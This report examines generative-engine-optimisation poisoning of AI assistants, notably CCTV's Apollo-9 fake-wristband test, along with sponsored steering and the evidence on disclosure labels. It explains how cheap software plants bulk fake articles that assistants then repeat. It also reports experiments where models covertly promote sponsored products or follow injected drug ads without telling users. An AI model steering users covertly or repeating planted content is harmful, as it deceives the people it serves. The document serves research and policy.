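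Chen and Zhu argue that the responsibility of an assistant's provider should depend on how much control it had, whether it was at fault and what harm followed. The provider should not bear full responsibility whenever the assistant cites a false page, but it also cannot excuse itself by calling its technology neutral. They add that removing the original article is often not enough, because copies survive on other sites and in caches. They want the punished company to contact those sites, and the provider to act if the same falsehood keeps returning.

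Since September 2025, AI-generated content has also needed a visible label and a hidden technical one, as the Shanghai market regulator (2026) explains in a reply to a local legislator. These labels show that software wrote a text but don't disclose whether a seller paid for it. They could help against planted content if providers used the hidden label to give less weight to mass-produced articles. Baifu wrote its articles with AI tools that should have added such labels, but a firm willing to invent awards may also be willing to remove them.

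### The mattress under Chinese law

Paid placement is again the easiest of the four routes to deal with. If a maker pays for its mattress to appear in an answer, the mention is an advertisement and consumers must be able to recognise it as one. The Chinese regulator would not first have to decide whether the answer is a search result, as an EU authority might. If the assistant searches the web, the 2016 search rules may also apply, including the limit on paid results. A fine of up to 100,000 yuan is small for ByteDance or Alibaba, but an order to change how their assistants rank products, like the one Baidu received, could cost them far more.

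The law is less clear on hidden steering, where an assistant secretly favours its provider's partners. A provider that promised neutral advice while doing this would be making a false claim about its own service. If it had made no such promise, the regulator might try to treat the favoured mentions as advertising, which would be difficult if nobody had paid for them. The regulator could also use China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which cover generative systems and require providers to publish the purpose and main workings of their algorithms. A description that left out a preference for partner brands would arguably be incomplete, but no regulator seems to have brought such a case over an assistant.

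Both the maker and the GEO firm can be liable for planted content. Chen and Zhu would place the main responsibility on a maker that ordered the fabrication or knowingly let it happen. A GEO firm that invented the claims itself, or knowingly helped, would be liable separately and could not plead that it only provided a technical service. Liao Huaixue, a lawyer quoted by the World Internet Conference, says a maker's plea of ignorance has "limited weight" because the maker starts the work and benefits from it most.

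China has no specific rule on commissions for shopping agents comparable to the one the European Commission has proposed. The nearest rule, in the E-Commerce Law, requires shopping platforms to mark products as advertising if sellers bid for their rank. Whether a shopping agent counts as a platform depends on what it does. *广东省网络交易经营者反不正当竞争合规指引*, a compliance guide for online traders in Guangdong province, states that social media and livestreaming services take on a platform's duties if they provide sellers with services such as product browsing, ordering and payment. An agent that offers all three might qualify by the same reasoning. But if it buys the mattress with the highest commission without showing the user a ranked list, there is nowhere to put the label.

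## When does public exposure change what companies do?

CCTV exposed the GEO trade on its 315 Gala two months before officials in Beijing inspected Baifu Technology. Exposure is supposed to drive away a company's customers and frighten other companies into behaving better. It has improved the conduct of American employers and water utilities, and probably of some AI developers. After the 2026 Gala, most AI assistants soon stopped recommending the fake product CCTV showed, but GEO firms kept selling planted content.

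### The Apollo-9 test

CCTV's reporters first approached GEO sellers. A manager surnamed Wang said his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any AI platform, according to 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, which reproduces CCTV's text of the segment. Because the assistants' algorithms changed every week, he said, his firm had to keep feeding them new articles. Another seller, surnamed Cheng, said people trust the answers because they don't know they are looking at an advertisement.

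An industry insider then showed the reporters how it worked. He bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and typed in the details of an imaginary smart wristband, the Apollo-9. (China Daily credits the reporters with inventing the wristband, but CCTV's own text credits the insider.) The details included "quantum entanglement sensing", a "black hole-level" battery life and a blood glucose monitor that did not pierce the skin. Liqing quickly produced more than ten articles, with made-up customer feedback and a score that put the Apollo-9 first in its industry. It then logged in to accounts the insider had prepared on publishing platforms and posted two of the articles.

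Two hours later, he asked an assistant what the Apollo-9 was like. The assistant repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband to older people and health enthusiasts. Its source was an article he had published that morning.

Like Germain's hot-dog page, the article had no competition. The insider's next test was harder. Over three days he used Liqing to publish 11 articles: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". He then asked AI assistants to recommend a smart health wristband, without naming a brand, and two of them placed the Apollo-9 high in their lists. CCTV did not report how many assistants he asked or how many times, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

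The method was cheap. According to aritang, a blogger who cites CCTV's finance channel, the software cost 39.9 yuan (less than $6), and GEO packages ranged from 299 to 6,600 yuan for a year. Other firms charged thousands of yuan a quarter. Lv writes in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one of them charged by the keyword and promised results within seven working days.

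### The names CCTV left out

CCTV named Liqing and the company that ran it, Lisi Culture Media. The company's boss, surnamed Li, told the reporter that everyone in the GEO trade was "poisoning" AI. He agreed that this was bad, but said his firm could also plant damaging claims about a client's competitors. CCTV identified the other sellers only by surname and did not name any of their clients.

The broadcast did not name the assistants either (Jungco, 2026, *China Probe*). ByteDance said such systems had not affected its assistant Doubao, and Alibaba said they had not affected the reasoning of its Qwen model. Viewers could not check either statement against the broadcast. Alibaba's statement also does not address the complaint, because a model can reason well from a false article and still recommend a wristband that does not exist.

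CCTV therefore spared the companies with the most valuable reputations. Doubao alone had about 155 million weekly users in December 2025, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*, and probably few of them had heard of Lisi Culture Media before the Gala.

### How the assistants learned that Apollo-9 was fake

A day after the broadcast, some users were still getting recommendations for the Apollo-9. The Star reports that most assistants soon changed their answers to say it was not a real product.

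aritang argues that the assistants had not learned to detect the deception. Before 15 March, the insider's articles were almost the only pages about the Apollo-9. Within hours, news reports about the hoax outnumbered them. An assistant that searched for the product then found mostly pages calling it fake, and repeated them just as it had repeated the planted articles.

This corrects the answer about one product but leaves the weakness in place. If a mattress maker invented a sleep institute, no national broadcaster would have debunked it, and the maker's own pages would again be the main source. According to aritang's blog, someone on the video site Bilibili repeated the test with a different fake product the day after the Gala, and the assistants were fooled again. The blog's account is second-hand and does not say which assistants failed, but the result is what one would expect if nobody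 had fixed the weakness.

The problem continued well after March, and not only in China. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four English-language tools cited the concept within a week. Most of the researchers' posts on other topics had no such success, which fits the earlier evidence that subjects with little competing material are the easiest to manipulate.

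### What AI companies changed

By June, most leading Chinese assistants had improved their source labels and warnings and were doing more about abnormal content, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). The newspaper also cites Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association, who says DeepSeek sorts its sources into tiers. The top tier contains government websites, brands' registered sites, reports by recognised institutions and central state media. Licensed local and trade media come next, and DeepSeek treats self-published accounts without a news licence as high-risk.

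This policy would have made the Apollo-9 test harder, because the insider used only self-published accounts. But GEO firms can adapt. An employee of one firm told Beijing Youth Daily that the firm already pays for articles on news sites because assistants give them more weight, and uses self-published accounts for bulk material and for articles that news sites would reject. A tier system may just raise the price of planting content, and some of the extra money would go to the news sites that publish it.

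On 17 October, DeepSeek opened its search service to other developers and said it would filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-generated text. 寻空 (2026) points out in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that announcing a filter does not mean DeepSeek can recognise every kind of manipulation.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to CCTV. Developers already had a reason to act, because an assistant full of disguised advertising will lose users. The government had also made AI data poisoning a priority in a campaign against the misuse of AI.

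### Did the trade shrink?

DoNews' *GEO黑幕揭开之后的三个月* (June 2026) gives the most favourable account. It reported that the industry had panicked and then split. Firms that flooded the web with AI-written articles were losing ground, while those that built databases of accurate information for their clients were growing quickly. Before the Gala, the cheapest firms had been publishing 300 to 500 articles a day for a client who paid little more than 1,000 yuan a month, or less than 0.1 yuan per article.

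Its main source, however, is the founder of Pallas AI, a GEO firm of the second kind. He had been losing business to the cheap firms, and on the night of the broadcast he joked to a partner that it would help Pallas if the Gala exposed them. He is probably right that some clients became more careful, but he also benefits if potential clients believe it.

Other reporters found less change:

- On 18 June, 古廿 (2026), in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, described packages from 9.9 yuan to several thousand, with sellers still promising a place in the top three.
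- On 24 June, Beijing Youth Daily concluded that the trade had never disappeared and that exposure had made it better known.
- In August, Caixin Global reported that GEO sellers working for listed companies guaranteed that 80% to 90% of investors who asked an assistant about earnings would see the company's version.
- In late September, Yicai still found fabricated rankings and mass publication to be widespread.

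Beijing Youth Daily reported that some sellers who had offered to influence a model's answers were, by June, more often advertising "source management" or more accurate "brand cognition". The new terms may reflect a more honest service, or they may just make the old one harder for a regulator to find.

Market figures cannot show whether public exposure changed what companies do. Lv reports that the research firm iiMedia put China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to reach 94.2 billion in 2026. Jungco, citing research reported by the South China Morning Post, puts the 2025 market at about 250 million yuan, less than a hundredth of iiMedia's figure. The two must be counting different things, and with estimates that far apart, nobody could detect even a 50% fall in the market.

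It is also unclear whether Lisi withdrew its software or lost any customers. By 17 March, more than ten firms had signed an industry pledge not to manipulate AI answers, but they gave up nothing by signing. Local regulators later imposed small fines on GEO firms, although to do so they had to establish what each firm had done.

### How exposure is supposed to work

A mattress company has reason to fear a television exposé because shoppers may buy elsewhere, its share price may fall, and banks and retailers may become reluctant to deal with it. Competitors that see what happened may also stop doing the same thing. This deterrent effect could be the most valuable to an agency, because one press release can reach thousands of companies that the agency has no time to inspect.

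Managers may also care about their company's good name for its own sake. *The Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983), by Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite, examines 17 large companies that had been through scandals. The financial damage was often modest, but executives disliked the loss of prestige, and many companies made reforms.

CCTV's Gala has had a strong effect on some large companies. In March 2013, it accused Volkswagen of selling cars with defective gearboxes, and within a week the company announced a recall of 384,181 vehicles. The same broadcast accused Apple of giving Chinese customers a worse warranty than customers elsewhere. Apple at first denied treating them badly, but state media kept up the criticism, and on 1 April Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised and announced better terms.

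Both were famous brands with millions of Chinese customers, and Volkswagen was also under pressure from China's quality regulator, which called for a recall the day after the programme. In China, an exposé is often a sign to companies that official action may follow. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, by the advertising lawyers' network GALA, describes the 2026 segment as a "policy signal" of this kind. The same exposé might have less effect on companies if it came from a broadcaster without government backing.

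In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo examined share prices after British financial regulators announced penalties against listed companies. The companies lost nearly nine times as much in market value as they paid in penalties and compensation. But share prices fell only when the misconduct had hurt people the companies did business with, such as customers and investors, rather than just third parties.

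This makes it hard to change a GEO firm's behaviour by shaming it. Its customers are sellers who want to appear in AI answers, not the shoppers it deceives. A programme that shows the firm getting a non-existent wristband to the top of a list damages its reputation with shoppers, who don't hire it, and demonstrates to sellers that its product works.

By the same reasoning, the mattress maker and the company behind the assistant are better targets for exposure than the GEO firm. Misled shoppers are the mattress maker's customers and the assistant's users, so both companies have more to lose. Beijing Youth Daily reports that many GEO clients are small or new brands that cannot afford major advertising campaigns, but even these brands need shoppers to trust them.

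Exposure might also hurt GEO firms if it focused on how they treat their own clients, because a seller who doesn't mind deceiving shoppers may still object to paying 6,600 yuan for a staged screenshot. A woman who worked undercover at one firm in Beijing told Yicai that faking the results shown to clients was a standard part of the business. 古廿 points out that an assistant's answer changes with the model, the wording and the user's account, so even a real screenshot of a top-three recommendation proves very little.

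### Evidence from published violations

The strongest evidence that exposure deters other companies comes from workplace safety. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that received large penalties, usually of $40,000 or more. Matthew Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, which should have been alike in most other respects. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

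Those employers knew that OSHA could inspect them too, and they probably worried about how their own workers would react to similar news. A GEO firm has less to fear, because inspections are rare and its staff already know what they are writing.

In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water utilities in Massachusetts. A federal rule required utilities to report their violations to customers, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every household. The larger utilities cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households could not easily switch to another water supplier, so public exposure can evidently reduce violations even without lost sales.

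Evidence about restaurants is more disputed. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the hospital result with better data and found that it did not hold up. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, and illness afterwards also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Changes that follow exposure may have happened anyway, including those Chinese AI companies made after the Gala.

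In 2018, the *Gender Shades* project published the error rates of face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three programs misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Within seven months of the first test, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

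The comparison is imperfect, because nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's software earlier, and the three named companies may already have been planning improvements. Still, it suggests what CCTV might have achieved by naming the assistants that recommended the Apollo-9. The researchers had published a specific fault that the companies could fix and outsiders could measure again.

### A firm, a product, a practice or nobody

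These campaigns differed in what they named, and so in who could respond:

| What the exposure names | Example | Who can respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | CCTV on Lisi Culture Media; OSHA's press releases | Customers, workers, investors and regulators | Has little effect if the firm's customers want the service |
| A product | The *Gender Shades* error rates | Buyers, who can switch, and the developer, who can fix it | The result may be out of date after the next update |
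| A practice | CCTV's demonstration of planted content | AI developers, lawmakers and wary users | Each company can say that the problem lies elsewhere |
| Nobody | The FTC's published warning letter without recipients' names; overall results of EU sweeps | The companies contacted privately, and lawmakers | Shoppers do not know whom to avoid |

The 2026 Gala mainly exposed a practice. It also named one firm and its software, but this could have served as a recommendation, because viewers who wanted to copy the method now knew which program to buy.

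Exposing a practice can still be useful. Most people probably did not know that sellers could plant an assistant's answer, and a user who has seen the Apollo-9 story may check the sources next time. The Star found that some Chinese users trusted chatbots less after the broadcast. But a general loss of trust hurts every assistant equally, so a developer that has spent heavily on filtering gains no advantage over one that has done none.

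Exposing a product's faults seems the most promising way to influence an AI company. Suppose the consumer group Which? asked five AI assistants to recommend mattresses every month and published how often each one named a brand that did not exist. The company with the worst result would have a specific figure to improve, and the one with the best could advertise it. The test would be much less effective at catching assistants that secretly favored brands that paid for recommendations, because those brands would be real and outsiders would not know about the payments.

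### When the accuser is wrong

Publicity can hurt a company before anyone has proved it did something wrong. In November 1959, the US health secretary warned that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. Sales collapsed just before Thanksgiving. Most of the crop turned out to be clean, and the government later compensated growers.

The cranberry scare features prominently in Ernest Gellhorn's *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), the classic legal study of the subject. Gellhorn accepted that agencies need to warn the public, but worried that they could use press releases to punish targets without a hearing. Courts offered them little protection. In 1968, a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to announce a complaint against the Cinderella finishing schools before it had proved the allegations.

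In 1973 the Administrative Conference, a US government advisory body, responded to Gellhorn's work by recommending that agencies adopt written rules for publicity. It said agencies should make accurate announcements, give companies advance notice where practicable and correct any mistakes of their own. Nathan Cortez found in 2011 that such safeguards were still largely missing, although the internet had made damaging announcements spread faster and last longer.

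Broadcasters can be wrong too. During the 2017 Gala, CCTV accused the Japanese retailer Muji of selling food from parts of Japan covered by an import ban that China imposed after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Muji replied that CCTV had misread the label. The Tokyo address was the parent company's registered office, and the food came from Fukui and Osaka, which the ban did not cover.

Such mistakes are more likely with AI assistants because their answers vary. If a campaign names a company based on a single screenshot, the company could fairly call the result a fluke. A campaign could sensibly run the repeated tests that Chen and Zhu recommend for legal proof, and publish its questions, dates and full results. The *Gender Shades* researchers also sent their results to the companies before publication, which gave the companies a chance to point out errors.

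AI assistants may also keep repeating an accusation. *GEO Experiment* describes how the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked an AI model about the agency's weaknesses and got the answer that it had a high turnover of account managers. The claim came from the only bad review Seer had received in 24 years, and Seer had no figures to show whether it was true. A false accusation on national television would leave far more material for an assistant to find, so the correction has to be as easy to find as the accusation.

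### Who chooses the targets

CCTV is a state broadcaster, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to worry about the information people get from AI. The China Media Project sees the Apollo-9 segment as part of a coordinated campaign. Four days before the segment aired, Miao Wei, a senior political adviser, had warned in the *People's Daily* about "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase associated with hostile Western influence. The China Media Project's director, David Bandurski, argues that real harm to consumers helps justify measures that also extend political control over AI.

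The 2013 campaign against Apple raised similar suspicions. After the broadcast, the actor Peter Ho criticised Apple in a post that ended with what looked like an instruction to publish it at about 8:20. Ho said that someone had hacked his account, but many Chinese internet users concluded that the outrage was organised. In 2014, prosecutors detained the director of CCTV's finance channel, which produces the Gala, on suspicion of bribery.

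Commercial interests can influence the choice as well. Xinhuanet's GEO service, which opened two months after the Gala, competes for clients with some of the firms that CCTV exposed.

None of this makes the Apollo-9 story false. Anyone can repeat the test, and the reporters and researchers who tried similar ones outside China got similar results. Biased selection mostly affects which stories go unreported. The Gala might be unlikely to cover an assistant that favoured a state-owned company's products, just as a consumer magazine that depended on OpenAI's advertising might hesitate to criticise ChatGPT.

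An agency can limit its own discretion by fixing the criteria in advance. OSHA normally issued a press release whenever a penalty reached a set cutoff, whoever the employer was. A consumer body could test every AI assistant with more than a certain number of users and publish all the results, including the good ones. Several independent testers would be better still, since they are unlikely to share the same political or commercial loyalties.

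### Short memories and new imitators

Attention to the Gala rises suddenly. The media-monitoring firm Wisers, in *2024年315全媒体舆情分析与品牌洞察报告* (2024), counted more than 1.43 million social media items about the 2024 programme and related topics in the first half of March, with a peak on the night of the broadcast. Its data stop at ten the next morning, too early to measure how quickly people lost interest. But a company that expects the story to be over in a week can apologise, wait for attention to fade and continue as before.

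Companies have less reason to wait out criticism if they expect it to be repeated. Apple changed its warranty after two weeks of criticism, and Facebook removed most of its groups for trading fake reviews only after Britain's competition authority returned to it. CCTV could repeat the Apollo-9 test with a new product at the next Gala and name any assistant that recommended it. This would give developers a deadline for fixing their assistants, which a single broadcast did not.

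Demonstrating a manipulation technique in public also teaches people how to use it. The reported copy on Bilibili appeared within a day, and Wang Dingtao, who works for a digital culture industry alliance in Beijing, told Beijing Youth Daily that since the Gala companies had become clearer about wanting to appear in AI answers. Some of that demand would have arisen anyway, because GEO firms were already advertising on major shopping sites and the trade was growing before CCTV covered it. Withholding the report would mainly have kept shoppers from learning about the practice.

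CCTV could still have revealed less about how to manipulate AI assistants. Security researchers often report a flaw to a software company privately and publish the details after the company has had time to fix it. A broadcaster could likewise warn AI developers privately, perhaps 90 days ahead, and then show the public which assistants still failed. It could also show the result without naming the program that produced it, unless the publicity was likely to hurt the seller more than help. That seems doubtful for a program that cost 39.9 yuan and got a fictitious wristband onto two recommendation lists.

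## Do disclosure labels work inside a conversation?

A disclosure label protects shoppers only if they notice it, understand it and give the recommendation less weight. Many people don't notice labels even on an ordinary web page. A label seems to be even less effective inside a conversation, because an AI assistant can keep arguing for a product after disclosing that the recommendation is sponsored.

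### What readers make of labels on a page

People can resist an attempt to persuade them only once they recognise it, according to a theory that Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) apply to native advertising. Recognition depends on experience with similar material, and that experience goes out of date when advertisers change their formats. In many of the experiments they review, fewer than 20% of readers recognised a sponsored article as an advertisement. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* reports that the figure was below 10% in Amazeen and Wojdynski's later study of 738 US adults.

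The position and wording of a label make a large difference. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran two tests with 242 consumers (Netimperative, 2016). Eye-tracking showed that 90% of readers looked at a label in an outlined box in the middle of an article, compared with 60% for one at the bottom and 40% for one at the top. Readers were seven times more likely to recognise paid material when the label read "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it read "brand voice" or "presented by". Even so, fewer than one in five readers recognised the advertisements overall, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

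In research published in 2017, FTC staff took four search ads and four native ads, half on desktop computers and half on phones, and made a clearer version of each. The changes included replacing "Sponsored" with "Ad" and altering colours, fonts and shading, according to the National Law Review. MediaPost's *FTC* reports that 24 people saw the ads roughly as they had originally appeared, and another 24 saw the clearer versions. Recognition of the ads as ads rose by 10% to 45%, according to the Native Advertising Institute's *Small Changes in Disclosures Can Have a Big Impact on Ad Recognition*, though a significant share of people still missed some of them.

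The FTC concluded that simple design changes can greatly increase recognition. Each group had 24 people, so one person accounts for about four percentage points, and the smaller gains could be due to chance. The larger gains fit what Wojdynski and Evans found.

Readers who notice a label may still misread it. In a survey of 542 people by the content marketing company Contently, half thought "Sponsored Content" meant that a sponsor had paid for the article and influenced it (Fortune, 2014). A fifth thought that the publication's own editors had produced the article and the sponsor had only funded it. Readers who believe this have little reason to doubt the article's product recommendations.

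Readers do benefit from recognising an advertisement. In the study of 738 adults, the few who realised that the article was one argued more with its claims. Amazeen and Muddiman found in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?* that warning readers about native advertising beforehand made them more likely to spot it, but publishers lost credibility, online publishers more so than established ones. Publishers therefore have a reason to keep their labels inconspicuous, and critics have accused both Twitter and the New York Times of making theirs less noticeable.

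Influencers often omit the label, as the EU's sweep showed. The limbic's *Wave of ‘pharma influencers’ sidesteps drug marketing rules* describes a study of social media posts about drugs in which close to 80% were potentially undisclosed marketing. GALA's *Blurred Lines* summarises an FTC report that found many children and teenagers cannot tell when a company has paid an influencer to feature a product. These studies are evidence that the rules often fail to produce a label or an informed audience, but they do not measure how much a clear label would change what followers buy.

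### What happened when assistants promoted products

The first experiments on chatbots used older models. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) found that a conversational model could significantly shift people's preferences without their noticing. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Some versions included personalised product mentions in their answers, and some of those versions also showed a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner.

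About half of the people whose chatbot had the link did not notice it, and only three or four of the 58 clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot why it was mentioning products or told it to stop. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but they found the chatbot with labelled ads less trustworthy and more intrusive. These ratings give providers a reason to leave the label off.

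*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. In every group, software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

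| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

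A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero. The group's score is the average over all its participants.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, whether people searched or chatted, but the model's words made a large difference. Adding a warning and labels doubled the detection score, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

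Labels may still have some effect. Each group had about 400 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly ten points, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. The labelled test also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. Even if a label cut the rate by ten points, people would still choose sponsored books almost twice as often as they did when the model described every book neutrally.

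Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for policy arguments, which were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an AI model, a human expert or no one. The comparison is loose because those labels disclosed who wrote a message, not who paid for it.

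It is harder to say whether the persuasion left people worse off. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. It fell just as much among people who had seen labels throughout, so they apparently learned something from the researchers' explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

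The second choice probably understates regret, because people could exchange their book only for a dollar, not for another book. The design also limited the possible harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random from the search results and so should have suited people as well as the others did, on average. Outside the experiment, a mattress maker may pay for recommendations because its mattress is worse or costs more.

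*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 64.6% called advertising in answers unacceptable and 4.2% called it acceptable. The sample is very small, but taken with the detection scores, the result suggests that many people would dislike a practice they would fail to notice.

### Why a conversation is harder to label than a page

A publisher can label an advertisement on a page, but in a conversation much of the influence may come from how the assistant describes the competing products. Salvi and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to its rivals or described them briefly and flatly. People were also more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model tailored its pitch to them. On average, the unrestrained persuaders wrote 67 more words about a sponsored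 book than about an unsponsored one. These are correlations, since the models chose their tactics in each conversation.

Suppose an assistant explains at length how the first mattress suits a side sleeper with a bad back, says the second "may feel firm to some people," and never mentions the third. A "Sponsored" tag beside the first mattress is accurate, but the user can't tell from it that the assistant described the second less favorably and left out the third. Every sentence in the answer may also be true. Outright fabrication was rare in the book experiment, but in the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, Grok 4.1 described the sponsored option in disproportionately glowing terms 96% of the time.

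An assistant can start steering a shopper before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shopping agents to study how an agent can influence a shopper through the questions it asks. An assistant that asks about back pain but never about budget makes an expensive orthopaedic mattress look like the natural choice. The study has no human participants, so it cannot show how well this works on people.

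*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that this sort of framing is more worrying than product mentions, because people cannot discount an influence they do not notice and its effects may build up over many conversations. It concedes that the evidence so far consists of scattered demonstrations that such influence is possible.

A label on an advertisement can also fail to reach the user. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports an experiment in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% of the time with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing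 it.

When the models answered in their own words, only 29.9% of the answers mentioned the advertisement, though a larger share repeated its claims. The model's input included the label, but a patient reading the answer would usually not have learned of it. The ads mostly changed which reasonable drug the models recommended and did not clearly increase recommendations of poor ones, so a doctor checking the answer might find nothing wrong with it.

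Speech raises a similar problem, because the assistant has to turn a small tag into words and a listener cannot glance back at it while comparing three mattresses. If a shopping agent reads the label on the user's behalf, the label may also affect what the agent buys. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites work by Allouah and colleagues showing that agents respond differently to "sponsored" labels and to a platform's endorsements. A seller could benefit if a marketplace replaced the word "sponsored" with wording that agents treat as an endorsement.

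### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Disclosure can backfire even when everyone understands it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by having people estimate the value of jars of coins with advice from others who could see the jars better. Some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. People who knew about this conflict of interest did not discount the advice enough. Advisers who had disclosed it exaggerated more, apparently because they felt the warning made exaggeration morally acceptable and expected people to discount their advice.

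A client may also take an adviser's disclosure as a sign of honesty. Something similar happened in the book experiment, where models in the labelled group occasionally presented sponsorship as evidence that a book was good or relevant.

Disclosure worked better in other experiments. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when clients got feedback on the advice and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish a bad adviser. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* describes an experiment in which some advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. Those who had to disclose it were more likely to refuse, since they could then tell clients they had nothing to gain. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, agree that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, but suggest it may be unnecessary where advisers compete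 for clients.

A duty to disclose commissions might persuade some AI providers to refuse them, since providers, like those advisers, are able to avoid the conflict of interest. Anthropic already uses the absence of ads in Claude to distinguish it from ChatGPT. Feedback is a weaker safeguard for shoppers, who may never find out that they overpaid and so have no reason to leave the assistant that advised them.

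Labels did not make the models in the book experiment exaggerate more. The models used nearly the same tactics in the labelled and unlabelled groups and described sponsored books at about the same length. But the researchers had already told the models in both groups to persuade. Labels are more likely to increase exaggeration through the people who write such instructions, if those people decide that a label entitles them to push harder.

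### Which remedy does the evidence support?

There is fairly good evidence for placing advertisements outside the answer. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 judgments on 258 conversations in which only the ad's position changed. It estimated each position's share of readers' overall preference, where 25% would mean no preference. Labelled ads scored 36% when placed after the answer and 25% when placed late in it. Readers also thought they would be most likely to click a labelled ad if it came after the answer, so keeping ads out of the text need not hurt advertisers.

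The drug experiment suggests that a box works only if the model never reads the advertisement. OpenAI promises this separation, but Snyder notes that a menu beside ChatGPT's ads lets users ask ChatGPT about them, which presumably lets the model read the ad. He also found an explanatory link under one ad but not under another. A box covers only the advertising that a provider chooses to put in it, not hidden steering or planted content.

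**A label in the sentence** is the weakest remedy on the evidence, at least for changing what people choose. It should still use a plain word such as "advertisement", and ordinary software rather than the model should add it, because the models that Wu and colleagues tested usually failed to make a sponsorship clear. The label may do more good by changing where providers place ads. Without a label, readers in the tests by Ai and colleagues preferred an ad late in the answer (35%) to one after it (28%). The label reversed that order, so a provider that had to label its ads would have a reason to move them out of the text.

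Those preferences come from people comparing two versions side by side, but nobody uses an assistant that way. Companies also cannot rely on AI models as a cheaper substitute for people when testing labels. Eight leading models judged the same pairs, and even the most consistent changed about a quarter of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the versions.

A provider could tell users at the start that it earns money from some sellers. Warning people beforehand helped them recognise native advertising. In the book experiment, though, a warning combined with labels did not clearly change what people chose, and Cain and colleagues found that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the bias. This disclosure is more useful to journalists, competitors and regulators than to users, because they can compare it with what the assistant does.

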